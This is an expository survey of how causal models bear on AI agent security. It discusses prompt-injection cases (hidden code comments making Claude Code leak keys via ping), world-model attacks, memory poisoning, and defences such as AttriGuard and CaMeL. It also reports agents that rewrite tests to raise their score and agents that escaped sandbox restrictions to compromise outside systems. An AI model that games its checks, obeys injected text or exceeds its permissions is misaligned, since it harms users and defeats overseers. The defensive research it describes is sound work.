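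A model can predict accurately with a wrong causal graph. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that a classifier built around a causal graph kept its accuracy even when the graph was heavily corrupted. A security team therefore cannot validate its graph with a good detection rate.

### An experiment to test a graph

A better test is to change what an agent's actions do and see whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. This is easiest when the defender owns the agent. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) shows that having an unfamiliar agent carry out plans in a simulator can reveal what its actions require and achieve. For example, if a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, the simulator can reveal that colour makes no difference. The result holds only where the rules stay fixed, the agent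 can see everything relevant and the effects of actions are certain.

Suppose a team believes that its coding agent rewrites tests because this raises its score. The team could secretly start scoring the agent on a protected copy of the tests, while still letting it edit the ordinary copy and see its score. In separate runs, it could announce this change without making it. The possible explanations predict different behaviour:

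| The agent | Scoring changes, no announcement | Announcement, no change |
|---|---|---|
| adapts to consequences | stops rewriting tests once it sees that this no longer helps | may stop, but resumes if it finds that rewriting still works |
| is merely suggestible | continues | stops |
| has a fixed habit | continues | continues |

Before testing, the team should write down which changes will matter if the graph is correct and which will not. A response to a change that should not matter, such as a different reporter's name, would show that the graph is wrong. Finding no response is weaker evidence that the graph is right. If one name in a million triggers a backdoor, a test of 10,000 random names has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

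To test whether outside attackers adapt to a spam filter, its operator could randomly assign senders to different versions and keep each version in place long enough for the senders to learn about it. Attackers who hide their ability to adapt would also lose more in a longer test. To look for attackers missing from the graph, the operator could pay outsiders for every successful attack without telling them which variables she has modelled. They might find an arrow she left out, but because they would be working for her payment, their choices would not show what a real attacker wants.

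## Whether robustness to changed conditions is robustness to an attacker

An agent can learn a causal model of its surroundings without an analyst drawing one. A fraud filter that keeps working as customers, prices and payment methods change has presumably learned something about what causes fraud. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well across a large enough set of changed environments must have learned a causal model of its environment. It does not follow that an agent with a good causal model will also withstand attackers.

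### Low regret requires a causal model

An agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

*δ* = E[*U*] under the best policy − E[*U*] under the agent's policy

Richens and Everitt calculate it separately for each changed environment, comparing the agent with the policy that would be best there.

The theorem covers *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value *v* with *f*(*v*), where *f* does not depend on any other variable. A local intervention can fix a value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. A *mixture* picks one of several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. The agent may also lose some of its observations. The theorem does not cover changes to the agent's decision or its utility function, new variables, or bias in which cases reach the agent.

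Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent knows which change has occurred and has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph over all the variables that affect its utility, along with their probabilities. They assume that no single policy is best in every environment, and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables its utility depends on. Classification usually meets the second assumption, since labelling a message as spam does not change whether it is spam.

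There are exceptions, such as a variable that changes an outcome's spread but never its average. These exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution, but an attacker who could set the parameters might choose an exception on purpose.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan) works through a small case whose numbers can describe a fraud filter. The filter labels payments as fraudulent or honest, and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It receives no information about a payment except which intervention is in force. An investigator who can watch only the labels wants to know how often payments from new accounts are fraudulent, and the true figure is 70%.

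1. She makes every payment come from a new account, and the filter answers "fraudulent".
2. She switches to a mixture. With probability *q* the payment comes from a new account, and otherwise she makes the payment honest.
3. She lowers *q* until the filter answers "honest". Since "fraudulent" is correct with probability 0.7*q*, the switch comes when 0.7*q* = 0.5, at *q* = 5/7.
4. She divides 0.5 by 5/7 and gets 0.7.

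A similar procedure for old accounts gives 10%. The two figures differ, so the age of an account affects fraud. If there were more variables, she would hold the others fixed while she varied the account's age.

A filter with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, a switch at 5/7 shows only that the figure for new accounts lies between 63% and 77%. The investigator can still tell that age matters if the figure for old accounts is 10%, but not if it is 65%. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links but never contains false ones.

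### What the later theorems add

Many agents change the things their utility depends on, as a coding agent changes the program it is repairing. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that such agents must also have learned a causal model. Their workshop paper assumes zero regret, a known utility function and prior knowledge of the graph around the decision, including how the action affects the variables it changes directly. It handles several agents by treating all but one as chance nodes with fixed policies, so an attacker modelled this way does not respond to a new defence.

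Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do without changed environments. Their agent pursues goals of up to *n* steps in an environment that it observes fully and whose rules never change. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, its choices reveal the probability *P* of each transition between states, with an error of at most

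√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned these probabilities at all.

The bound also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. With *n* = 100, *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005, about five times the event's probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. An attacker who can recreate the situation 1,000 times has a 63% chance of making the event happen at least once.

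Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of tests. His theorems allow random policies and incomplete observations. Each test is a bet on which of two incompatible outcomes will occur. If the agent bets wrongly with probability *w*, and the probability of one outcome differs from one half by *m*, then

regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

where regret is now the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. When one outcome has a probability of 0.9, an agent with a regret of 0.05 bets wrongly at most 6% of the time. When the probability is 0.55, it may bet wrongly up to 28% of the time. Low average regret therefore forces the agent to learn the distinctions that matter most for the tests.

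Average regret is a more realistic assumption for trained agents, but it gives less assurance against attack, because an attacker who finds a rare failure can exploit it every time. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that the goals never test. A backdoor's trigger is likely to be one of those states. His theorem recovers the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals, so it does not guarantee that an agent could work out whether a particular blocked message would have got through with different wording.

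### Which attacks count as changed conditions?

None of these theorems was written for security, although Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among the shifts that interventions can represent. The table applies the theorems' conditions to particular attacks.

| Attack | Do the allowed changes include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "meeting" to every message | yes | this is a local intervention |
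| Adding "meeting" only to spam | indirectly | the change depends on another variable, but a mixture can produce the same distribution of messages |
| Altering the model's weights | no | this changes how the agent decides |
| Poisoning the training data | no | the theorem starts from the finished policy |
| Tampering with the reward function | no | the utility function has to stay the same |
| Copying what the agent knows by querying it | no | nothing in the environment changes |

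The theorem still implies that if poisoned data leave an agent without a strong causal link, its regret must be high under at least one allowed change. An attacker who can bring about that change can exploit this weakness. But a backdoor such as the coding agent's hidden entry point need not raise regret if the tests do not detect it.

The proofs provide a method for stealing an agent's causal model. Richens and Everitt suggest recovering causal models from capable agents to understand the systems those agents control. A thief could use the same procedure if he could query how the agent would act under any change he described. He might need a great many queries, because the running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

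### Why a causal model is not enough

In the other direction, Richens and Everitt prove that a complete causal model is enough to compute the best policy for any specified intervention, and that small errors in the model lead to proportionately small regret. However, this applies only when the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

Suppose an attacker can make all payments to the fraud filter come from new accounts, of which 70% are fraudulent, or from old accounts, of which 10% are. A filter with a perfect causal model is right at least 70% of the time if it receives the attacker's choice as an input. Without that input, a filter with the same model can guarantee only 50% accuracy, by labelling each payment "fraudulent" or "honest" with equal probability. If it always used the label "fraudulent", it would be right only 10% of the time when the attacker chose old accounts, and if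 it always used "honest", it would be right only 30% of the time when he chose new ones.

Under the theorem, an agent can use a different policy for each attack, but a defender usually needs one policy that works against all of them. With indirect prompt injection, telling the agent which change has occurred would mean telling it which web page contains the hidden instruction, and that would already solve most of the problem. The worst-case guarantee for the stable blanket, by contrast, does concern a single fixed predictor.

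A filter with low regret can also have heavy losses. If an attacker sets the investigator's mixture to *q* = 5/7, half of all payments are fraudulent and the filter is right only half the time. Its regret is still zero, because no policy could do better without more information. This mixture is the switching point that reveals the filter's model, and the filter performs worst there.

An agent can try to infer what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe an agent that assigns probabilities to possible changes as well as to states of the world, and updates both as it observes more. They prove that this preserves the mathematical structure that an established family of planning methods relies on. But different changes can produce the same observations. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning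 half the tails into heads, or all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. The agent cannot tell which from the results, although the two kinds of tampering would affect a biased coin differently. Their framework also has no opponent who chooses the change in response to the agent's plan.

Even without an opponent, a correct causal graph may add little. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without the graph on matched data. When the models could observe everything, those without the graph predicted just as well under changed conditions. The graph helped when observations were incomplete and when the layout of the environment changed.

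### When the world model is the target

Some designs give an agent a separate *world model*, which predicts what an action would do before the agent takes it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can influence the commands that such an agent considers. In its threat model, the agent runs a command if the world model predicts a harmless result, so the attacker wants a command whose real effect differs from the prediction.

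The main example is a script that deletes old files before software is deployed. The script finds the project folder through the variable GITHUB_WORKSPACE, which the automated build service GitHub Actions normally sets. In the world model, the variable points to the project. On the agent's machine the variable does not exist, so the script deletes the contents of /bin, a folder of system programs.

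The world model in this example could represent cause and effect correctly, including exactly how the deletion command works, and still have the wrong value for one variable. In the terms of Richens and Everitt's theorem, moving from the build service to the agent's machine is an intervention on that variable, and the model received no information about it.

To measure such errors, Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories. They asked two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), to predict what each script would have printed after 30 seconds and its exit code, which shows whether it succeeded. They then ran the scripts in an isolated environment and counted only exact matches as correct.

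| Category | Example | Correct output, Qwen | Correct output, CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading code | a familiar search procedure with one step reversed, so that it never ends | 91% | 31% |
| Injected instructions | a comment that tells the model to print "error" | 96% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | a short function that runs for over an hour | 48% | 31% |
| Random results | three processes racing to write a letter | 31% | 9% |
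| Missing knowledge | an option that exists only in recent versions of a command | 41% | 9% |
| Outside conditions | the state of a network connection that may not exist | 5% | 11% |
| Long output | one word printed a million times | 25% | 16% |
| All scripts | | 48% | 23% |

Both models did best on injected instructions, perhaps because they had learned to simulate code instead of following instructions in the text. Better training might also fix the errors on misleading code. Other errors are harder to remove, because no program can predict the running time of every other program and a model cannot determine the state of a network it cannot observe.

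These figures do not measure how often an attack would succeed. A wrong guess about the order of three letters is harmless unless an attacker writes a script that runs malicious code only when the letters arrive in a certain order. Imgrund and colleagues did not publish a complete attack on an agent, and they know of no public agent system that relies on a world model. However, the scripts were not tuned to either model's mistakes, and an adaptive attacker would tune them.

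More worrying, the models tend to predict success, which is the wrong bias for a safety check. When a script finished normally, Qwen predicted the exit code correctly 97% of the time and CWM 88%. For the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, the figures were 49% and 1%. Planning can make such errors worse even without an attacker. A planner searching for the best action may pick one whose outcome the model predicts too optimistically, as the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

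A world model can also create new ways to attack the agent. It keeps a history of earlier commands and results, so a secret key that the agent has deleted from the machine may remain in the model's context. An attacker might get the agent to reveal the key, or infer it from the commands the agent runs. An attacker can also run up costs with a script that makes the model generate very long output. When Qwen tried to simulate a million repetitions of "hello", it wrote the word 18,380 times, and the agent would then have to read the result.

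Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted. The agent should look up facts such as the date or the state of the network instead of relying on the model's predictions of them, and the real run should use the same values. In the deletion example, checking the variable first would have exposed the problem. Running the model several times can reveal that a result depends on chance. Limits on time, memory and text contain some of the damage when a prediction is wrong. An agent that follows this advice can still use a world model to discard bad plans, but a favourable prediction should not give a command any permission it would otherwise lack.

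### What would close the gap

For a known set of attacks, part of the missing theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an environment has *N* yes-or-no variables, utility lies between 0 and 1, and every probability in the agent's model is within *ε* of the truth. Each attack replaces the rules for some variables with specified new ones. Correcting the model one variable at a time changes the expected utility of any policy, under any of the attacks, by at most *ε* per variable, and so by at most *Nε* in total.

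Suppose the agent picks the policy with the best worst case according to its model. The model's estimate may be up to *Nε* too high for that policy and up to *Nε* too low for the truly best one, so the agent's actual worst case is within 2*Nε* of the best achievable. With 20 variables and *ε* = 0.001, that gap is at most 0.04. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the policy before choosing an attack.

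But the argument assumes that the agent plans for the worst case, and an agent with a causal model may not. It also assumes that the set includes whatever the attacker will do. A more useful theorem would start from something a defender can test, such as whether the agent has low losses against a sample of attacks it was not told about, and would bound its losses from attacks outside the sample.

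An experiment could test whether more accurate causal models make agents safer in practice. Researchers would train many agents to the same average regret, recover a causal model from each agent's choices, and let attackers who know everything about the agents try to defeat them. If the agents with more accurate models lost less, a defender could treat accuracy as evidence of security. The researchers would then tell the agents what had changed and repeat the attacks, to measure how much of the loss came from not knowing about the attack.

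For separate world models, the experiment should count harmful actions instead of wrong predictions. One agent would run commands unchecked, another would consult a world model first, and a third would try each command on a disposable copy of the machine first. Attackers would adapt their attacks to each agent. If the agent with the world model ran as many harmful commands as the unchecked one, its predictions would have used extra computation without providing any protection.

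## Whether influence on an action shows that it was unauthorised

Authorisation is the user's or owner's permission for a particular action with a particular effect. A command can do exactly what a world model predicts and still be unauthorised. Causal tests such as AttriGuard and CausalArmor measure how much outside text influenced an action and treat too much influence as a sign of attack, but they do not measure authorisation directly.

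Ahad and colleagues question this with a simple case. A user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The agent could not pay Alice without the tool's answer, but the user chose Alice, and the answer carries no authority to change the recipient. If injected text in the answer led the agent to pay Mallory instead, outside text would again have supplied the account number, but only the payment to Mallory would be unauthorised.

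### Moving one value

To separate influence from authorisation, Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases, six each of bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a team chat. In one version of each case, the user supplies a value that the action needs, such as the account number. In another, a legitimate tool supplies that value, while the user's permission, the action and its effect stay the same. A third version replaces the action with an unauthorised one of the same type, such as a transfer to Mallory.

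They scored each version with CausalArmor's measure, which here is the user's support for the action minus the outside text's support, per token. A lower score means the action looks more like an attack. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so they reconstructed the measure from the paper. The reconstruction is not an exact copy, since 3.4% of attacks succeeded in a trial of the reconstructed defence, compared with at most 0.6% in Kim and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests.

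| | Llama 3.3 70B as scorer | Gemma 3 12B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack once the tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score from moving the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average score of the unauthorised action minus the authorised one | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which moving the value changed the score more than removing authorisation did | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

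The measure responds to unauthorised actions, but on average it responds more to a harmless change in where a value comes from. A rough calculation with made-up figures suggests why. Suppose the call has 20 tokens, eight of which are the digits of the account number. Without the text that contains the number, the model has to guess, and the log-probability of each digit falls from about 0 to −2.3. Containing the number therefore gives that text 8 × 2.3 / 20 = 0.92 of support per token. When the number moves from the request to the tool's answer, the request's support falls by 0.92 and the answer's rises by 0.92, so the score falls by 1.84. Replacing Alice's number with Mallory's hardly affects this part of the score, because Mallory's digits are just as hard to guess and come from the same place. In the experiment, the value that moved accounted for 99.7% of the change on Llama and 96.4%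 on Gemma.

With CausalArmor's default threshold, moving the value changed the verdict from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases on Llama and 18 on Gemma, and never the other way. A different threshold does not solve the problem, because one lenient enough to flag none of the authorised actions missed 75% of the unauthorised ones on Llama and 62.5% on Gemma.

Such cases also occur outside the constructed set. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 consequential decisions from harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request had more influence than outside text in 75% of the decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, but the result conflicts with the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' CausalArmor that the user's request has the most influence on any legitimate action.

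CausalArmor partly avoids this problem because it cleans the text it flags instead of blocking the action. If the cleaning leaves Alice's account number unchanged, as intended, she still gets her money. The reconstructed defence cleaned text unnecessarily in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, taking about 2.4 seconds each time, but Ahad and colleagues do not claim that any task failed as a result.

### Information and control

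The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) distinguishes between information and control. It argues that in legitimate work, the user's instruction is the main cause of the next action, and outside text supplies evidence and details. In an attack, the outside text becomes the decisive cause. Alice's account number is information, so it should remain after AttriGuard rewrites the text, and the second run should still pay her.

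The distinction still requires a judgement about authorisation. He and colleagues count a call as driven by outside text if the text's influence goes "beyond what is warranted by" the user's task, so someone has to decide what the task warrants. In the few attacks that beat AttriGuard by sending the agent to a website, the attacker only had to hint that the site had more information, without giving a command. He and colleagues maintain that the attribution was correct in these cases and that the attacker's goal overlapped with what the user might have authorised. They similarly say that when users let outside content decide what the agent does, a causal test cannot establish that the content is genuine.

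Ahad and colleagues tested how AttriGuard handles authorised and unauthorised calls by presenting 240 of each, ten for every case.

| | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed at once because the second run made the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached it, because the second run had made the same call. The data do not show whether the injected text caused these repeated calls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall blocking rates runs from 36 percentage points lower for unauthorised calls to 15 points higher, so it is unclear whether AttriGuard blocks unauthorised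 calls more often.

Yet AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes when agents ran from start to finish. On 14 benchmark tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without the defence and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The confidence interval for this reduction is wide, from 4 to 43 percentage points, but excludes zero.

Both results can be true because they are counts of different things. In the first test the experimenters supplied the calls, so half were unauthorised whether or not an agent would have made them. In the live runs the agent chose its own calls. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals and only two runs ended in the unauthorised outcome, so it probably stopped most of the unauthorised calls that the agent proposed. A block does not end a run, and after 12 of the 13 blocks the agent went on to do what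 the user had authorised.

Blocking an authorised action was more harmful. AttriGuard did this nine times in the runs with conflicting text, and the user did not get the authorised result in any of those nine cases. With the defence on, the share of runs that achieved the authorised result fell from 59% to 50% in runs without conflicting text, and from 86% to 74% where the outside text agreed with the user.

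The live runs also exposed a fault in the version of AttriGuard tested. After the defence returned a batch in which every result was empty, the next batch of calls could go ahead unchecked. This happened to 18 of 168 consequential calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. Only two defended runs ended in that outcome, so the fault may explain both failures. Ahad and colleagues reproduced the fault with the next call held fixed, and a small patch restored the check.

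A third defence, AgentWatcher, has a language model apply explicit rules to the most influential text. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones, separating them much better than any threshold did. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. An attacker who only wanted to stop Alice from getting paid might therefore succeed by adding a sentence that contradicts the user, although Ahad and colleagues tested only which actions were flagged, not whether payments failed.

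### Permissions around an untrusted model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, proposes judging an agent's action by whether a policy permits it, regardless of what caused the action. Similarly, when a program tries to open a file, an operating system checks the program's permissions, not what led to the request. The paper treats the model as an untrusted component. A *reference monitor*, which is software outside the model, would compare every action with a policy set by the user, an administrator or a developer. Text from outside sources could not widen that policy.

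This approach covers more than prompt injection. A coding agent with permission to edit the program but not the tests cannot rewrite the tests, whether an injected command, a backdoor or its own pursuit of reward led it to try.

The paper's evidence is an analysis of eleven attacks on real products, which found a failure to control the flow of information in all eleven. At least six also involved an agent with more privileges than its task required. In one attack, a prompt hidden in a code file told Anthropic's Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through the network command `ping`. Claude Code required human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but `ping` was exempt. In another, an injection made the coding agent Amp edit its own settings file, which allowed it to run the attacker's commands automatically.

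A causal test might have detected both attacks, since the agents had no reason to take these steps without the injected text. The test would have been less useful where the harm came from the agent's written output, which AttriGuard does not check. For instance, DeepSeek's chatbot decoded a malicious script that then ran in the user's browser, and Microsoft's Copilot put private data into a link for the user to click.

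The analysis is retrospective and did not involve building the missing protections and repeating the attacks. Claude Code already had a permission list, which failed because of one wrong entry. The paper also states that many of the defences it recommends depend on unsolved problems. The main problem is writing the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with every request. A language model could translate each request into permissions, but nobody can yet verify that the translation is correct.

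Permissions also fail if an agent finds a route that the monitor doesn't cover. In one incident, OpenAI's agents were working in separate sandboxes with some safeguards switched off. They used a shared software-package service to communicate and to get round network restrictions. They then compromised the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. The paper calls this a failure of implementation, because the package service could make unchecked internet requests for the agents. That seems right, but a defender who relies on permissions then has to find every such route, just as an analyst who relies on a causal graph has to find every arrow.

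### CaMeL and the cost of a fixed plan

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the payment to Alice, it would go through these steps:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program: look up Alice's account number, then transfer the money to it.
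2. An interpreter runs the program. If a value has to come out of free text, such as an email, a *quarantined* model without access to tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

Injected text cannot add a step to the program. It can only change a value, for example by replacing Alice's number with Mallory's, and the policy has to prevent that. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the payment to Mallory, but also the payment to Alice if the banking tool counts as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a more permissive, CaMeL-style example. Its email function requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken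 from untrusted text, so it would allow a substituted address as well as the correct one. Recording a value's source, like measuring its influence, therefore does not show whether the action was authorised, unless the policy also specifies which sources the user meant.

CaMeL is very secure in tests, but agents using it complete far fewer tasks than agents without a defence. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini, no static attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 37% and 38% of harmless tasks, compared with about 60% without a defence. On Gemini, tasks under attack took an average of 165 seconds, about five times as long as with AttriGuard. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30% of harmless tasks, also with no successful attacks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a different system from the similarly named AgentSentry, reports 31% utility with 99.3%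 of attacks blocked. The designers of competing defences ran all of these tests and may have had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems, but their results agree closely.

He and colleagues attribute the loss to planning without seeing the environment. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a landlord's notice requires, the privileged model has to write the program before the notice has been read. CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies, which *AutoDojo* (2026) describes as specific to each group of benchmark tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting every agent with CaMeL does not protect a system of cooperating agents.

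### A trusted source with the wrong value

In the Alice case, a source that looks suspicious supplies the right value. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) study the reverse case in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. A user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and nobody has injected anything, but the user did not authorise that recipient. AttriGuard would probably allow the email, because the agent has the same directory in the second run and could easily make the same mistake.

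In 50 such cases, a check based only on where each value came from allowed every wrong action. Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 of the matching harmless tasks. It compares the recipient, file path or other sensitive value with a list of what the user authorised, and uses a directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. A simplified imitation of CaMeL also blocked the 50 wrong actions, but it rejected 16 of the harmless tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the request.

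These results come from synthetic tasks, and the experimenters gave IntentFlow a correct list of what the user had authorised. A deployed system would have to infer that list from the request. In a separate test with web addresses that were often hard to resolve, IntentFlow stopped every attack but allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. When it could ask a user who always answered correctly, it allowed 28.

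Permissions that cover only the type of action are too coarse when an attacker wants the same type of action as the user. For example, a permission to "send money" does not distinguish a payment to Alice from a payment to Mallory. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that 18 attacks succeeded despite its permission system, and that in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task required.

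### Permissions that name a source

A permission can also specify where a value may come from. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. A language model given only the request and the tool descriptions writes a permission that ties the recipient to that bill, and a fixed program then checks each call. If an injected message leads the agent to try to make the same payment to a different account, the program blocks it because the account number did not come from the bill. If the agent needs a step that the permissions left out, a separate model decides whether to add it.

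In Alice's case, the agent would be permitted to pay the account that the bank's lookup returns for her name. An account number from the lookup would then raise no suspicion, but one from the notes on an old payment would. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 2 percentage points. In the tests that measured running time, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

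Other systems use similar rules. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), an agent that books a flight may take the flight number only from the results of its flight search. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a value that first arrives in an injected instruction does not become acceptable merely because it later reappears in ordinary tool results. None of these rules helps if the attacker can alter the designated source, for example by changing Alice's number in the bank's records.

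Causal tests could still be useful where permissions leave a choice open, and the systems paper suggests one use. A language model mixes everything it reads, so a monitor that tracks information has to assume that every output depends on every input, and soon treats everything as untrusted. Removing or changing one input at a time could show which inputs actually affected an action. But declaring a value safe because such a test found no influence would be risky, since these tests can miss influence that several passages share.

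A safer monitor would check permissions first and let the causal test add suspicion but never grant permission. It would allow calls that clearly fit the user's request, block calls that clearly violate it, and run the causal test on the rest. If outside text seemed to control a call, the monitor would ask the user about it. Kim and colleagues advise combining their causal test, CausalArmor, with minimal privileges and user confirmation for risky actions, and He and colleagues suggest that theirs, AttriGuard, could ask for confirmation instead of blocking. But Li and colleagues point out that people accept the vast majority of permission requests, so the monitor would have to ask rarely.

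### An experiment to compare the two positions

No published test compares these approaches on cases that separate influence from authorisation. Researchers could build one from Ahad and colleagues' design, with authorised and unauthorised actions whose values come from either the user or a tool. They would add Ameur and colleagues' cases, in which a trusted source supplies the wrong value, and vague requests that leave real choices to the agent. They would run the same agent on each case with no defence, with a causal test, with permissions, and with both, against attackers who know which defence is in place.

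A language model would have to write the permissions from the request alone, because experimenters who wrote them would be giving the defence the right answer. The researchers should also count final outcomes instead of the calls the defence blocked. They could not rely on the benchmark's own measure of success, since 13 of Ahad and colleagues' 420 live runs passed it even though the user never got the authorised result. The experiment would also need roughly 600 cases, instead of 24, to estimate the difference in blocking to within 5 percentage points instead of about 25.

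If permissions alone prevented as many unauthorised results as permissions and the causal test together, the test would be unnecessary. If the language model often wrote permissions that were too broad, they would allow some attacks that the causal test could catch. The causal test would be the better choice on its own only if it stopped attacks without blocking authorised actions that depend on looked-up values. That is unlikely for the current version of AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of authorised calls.

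## Whether the models reach attacks through memory and other agents

Suppose an email causes an agent to save Mallory's account number as Alice's in its memory. Weeks later the user asks the agent to pay Alice, and Mallory gets the money. By then the email may be gone, and a permission to use saved payees would allow the payment. If AttriGuard did not treat the memory as outside text, it would leave the wrong number in both of its runs and find nothing unusual.

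Most of the models described so far have one attacker and a short chain of decisions, but the theory allows longer chains. An item stored in memory adds a variable between the attack and the harm, and another agent adds a decision node. The hard parts are finding out which arrows exist, measuring their effects and solving the resulting game.

### Causal threat graphs

The survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) maps attack routes with a *causal threat graph*. Each node is a stage of an agent's processing or a state of the system, and an arrow means that compromising one node can lead to compromising the next. The analyst labels each arrow with the technique the attacker uses and the conditions it needs. In the payment example, the route runs from the email to the agent's context, then to its memory, then to its context in a later session, and finally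 to the transfer.

A defence removes an arrow from the causal graph. For example, asking the user to confirm every new payee would remove the arrow into memory. The attack remains possible if another path leads to the same transfer.

The survey also defines a *privilege-escalation distance*, the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the example, this distance is four. The measure counts every arrow equally, however hard the step is. Suppose one route has two steps that each work 10% of the time, and another has four steps that each work 90% of the time. The short route succeeds 1% of the time and the long one 66%, so closing the short route would double the distance but hardly reduce the risk.

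Unlike a threat graph, a causal game has equations or probabilities for its variables, and utilities that explain why an attacker would choose one route over another. A threat graph shows which routes remain after a defence cuts an arrow, but not whether the attacker would take one of them or give up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the graph as fixed for each deployment, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a new route. The graph is useful as an inventory, and an analyst could use it to list the variables for a game.

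### Measuring the harm from a stored item

To measure what a stored item does, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, start two copies of an agent in the same state. They save an original item in one copy and an altered version in the other, then give both copies the same later tasks. The loss *L* is the share of a task's checks that the agent fails. Their measure of severity is *counterfactual memory regret*:

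CMR = E[*L* with the altered item − *L* with the original item]

In one task, the agent had to email a client a summary and the minutes of a meeting. When the recipient in its memory was altered, the agent still wrote the right summary and attached the right file, but sent them to the wrong person. It failed one of three checks, so the loss rose from 0 to 1/3. This happened in all 30 pairs of runs, across six kinds of memory.

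The comparison measures the effect of memory only if the altered text cannot reach the agent by another route, so the experimenters removed that text from the prompt, the inbox and the logs before the later tasks. When they left such a route open, the measured regret rose.

Attack success rate is a cruder measure because here it counts only the tasks that the agent completes with the original item and fails with the altered one. It ignores how badly the agent fails and whether the alteration improves other tasks. One earlier attack succeeded in 2.5% of cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, yet the average loss fell by 0.069. When Zou and colleagues chose alterations from a fixed list by success rate, attack success rose by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but the loss gap rose by only 0.013. Choosing by regret raised the gap by 0.100 and kept the success rate high.

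To check whether the altered fact caused the harm, the researchers removed it and measured again. Regret fell by 0.34, compared with 0.02 when they removed an irrelevant fact. In 117 of 128 cases they could certify that the chosen alteration was within 0.05 of the most harmful one on the list. The certificate does not cover alterations missing from the list, and strategic training has the same limit.

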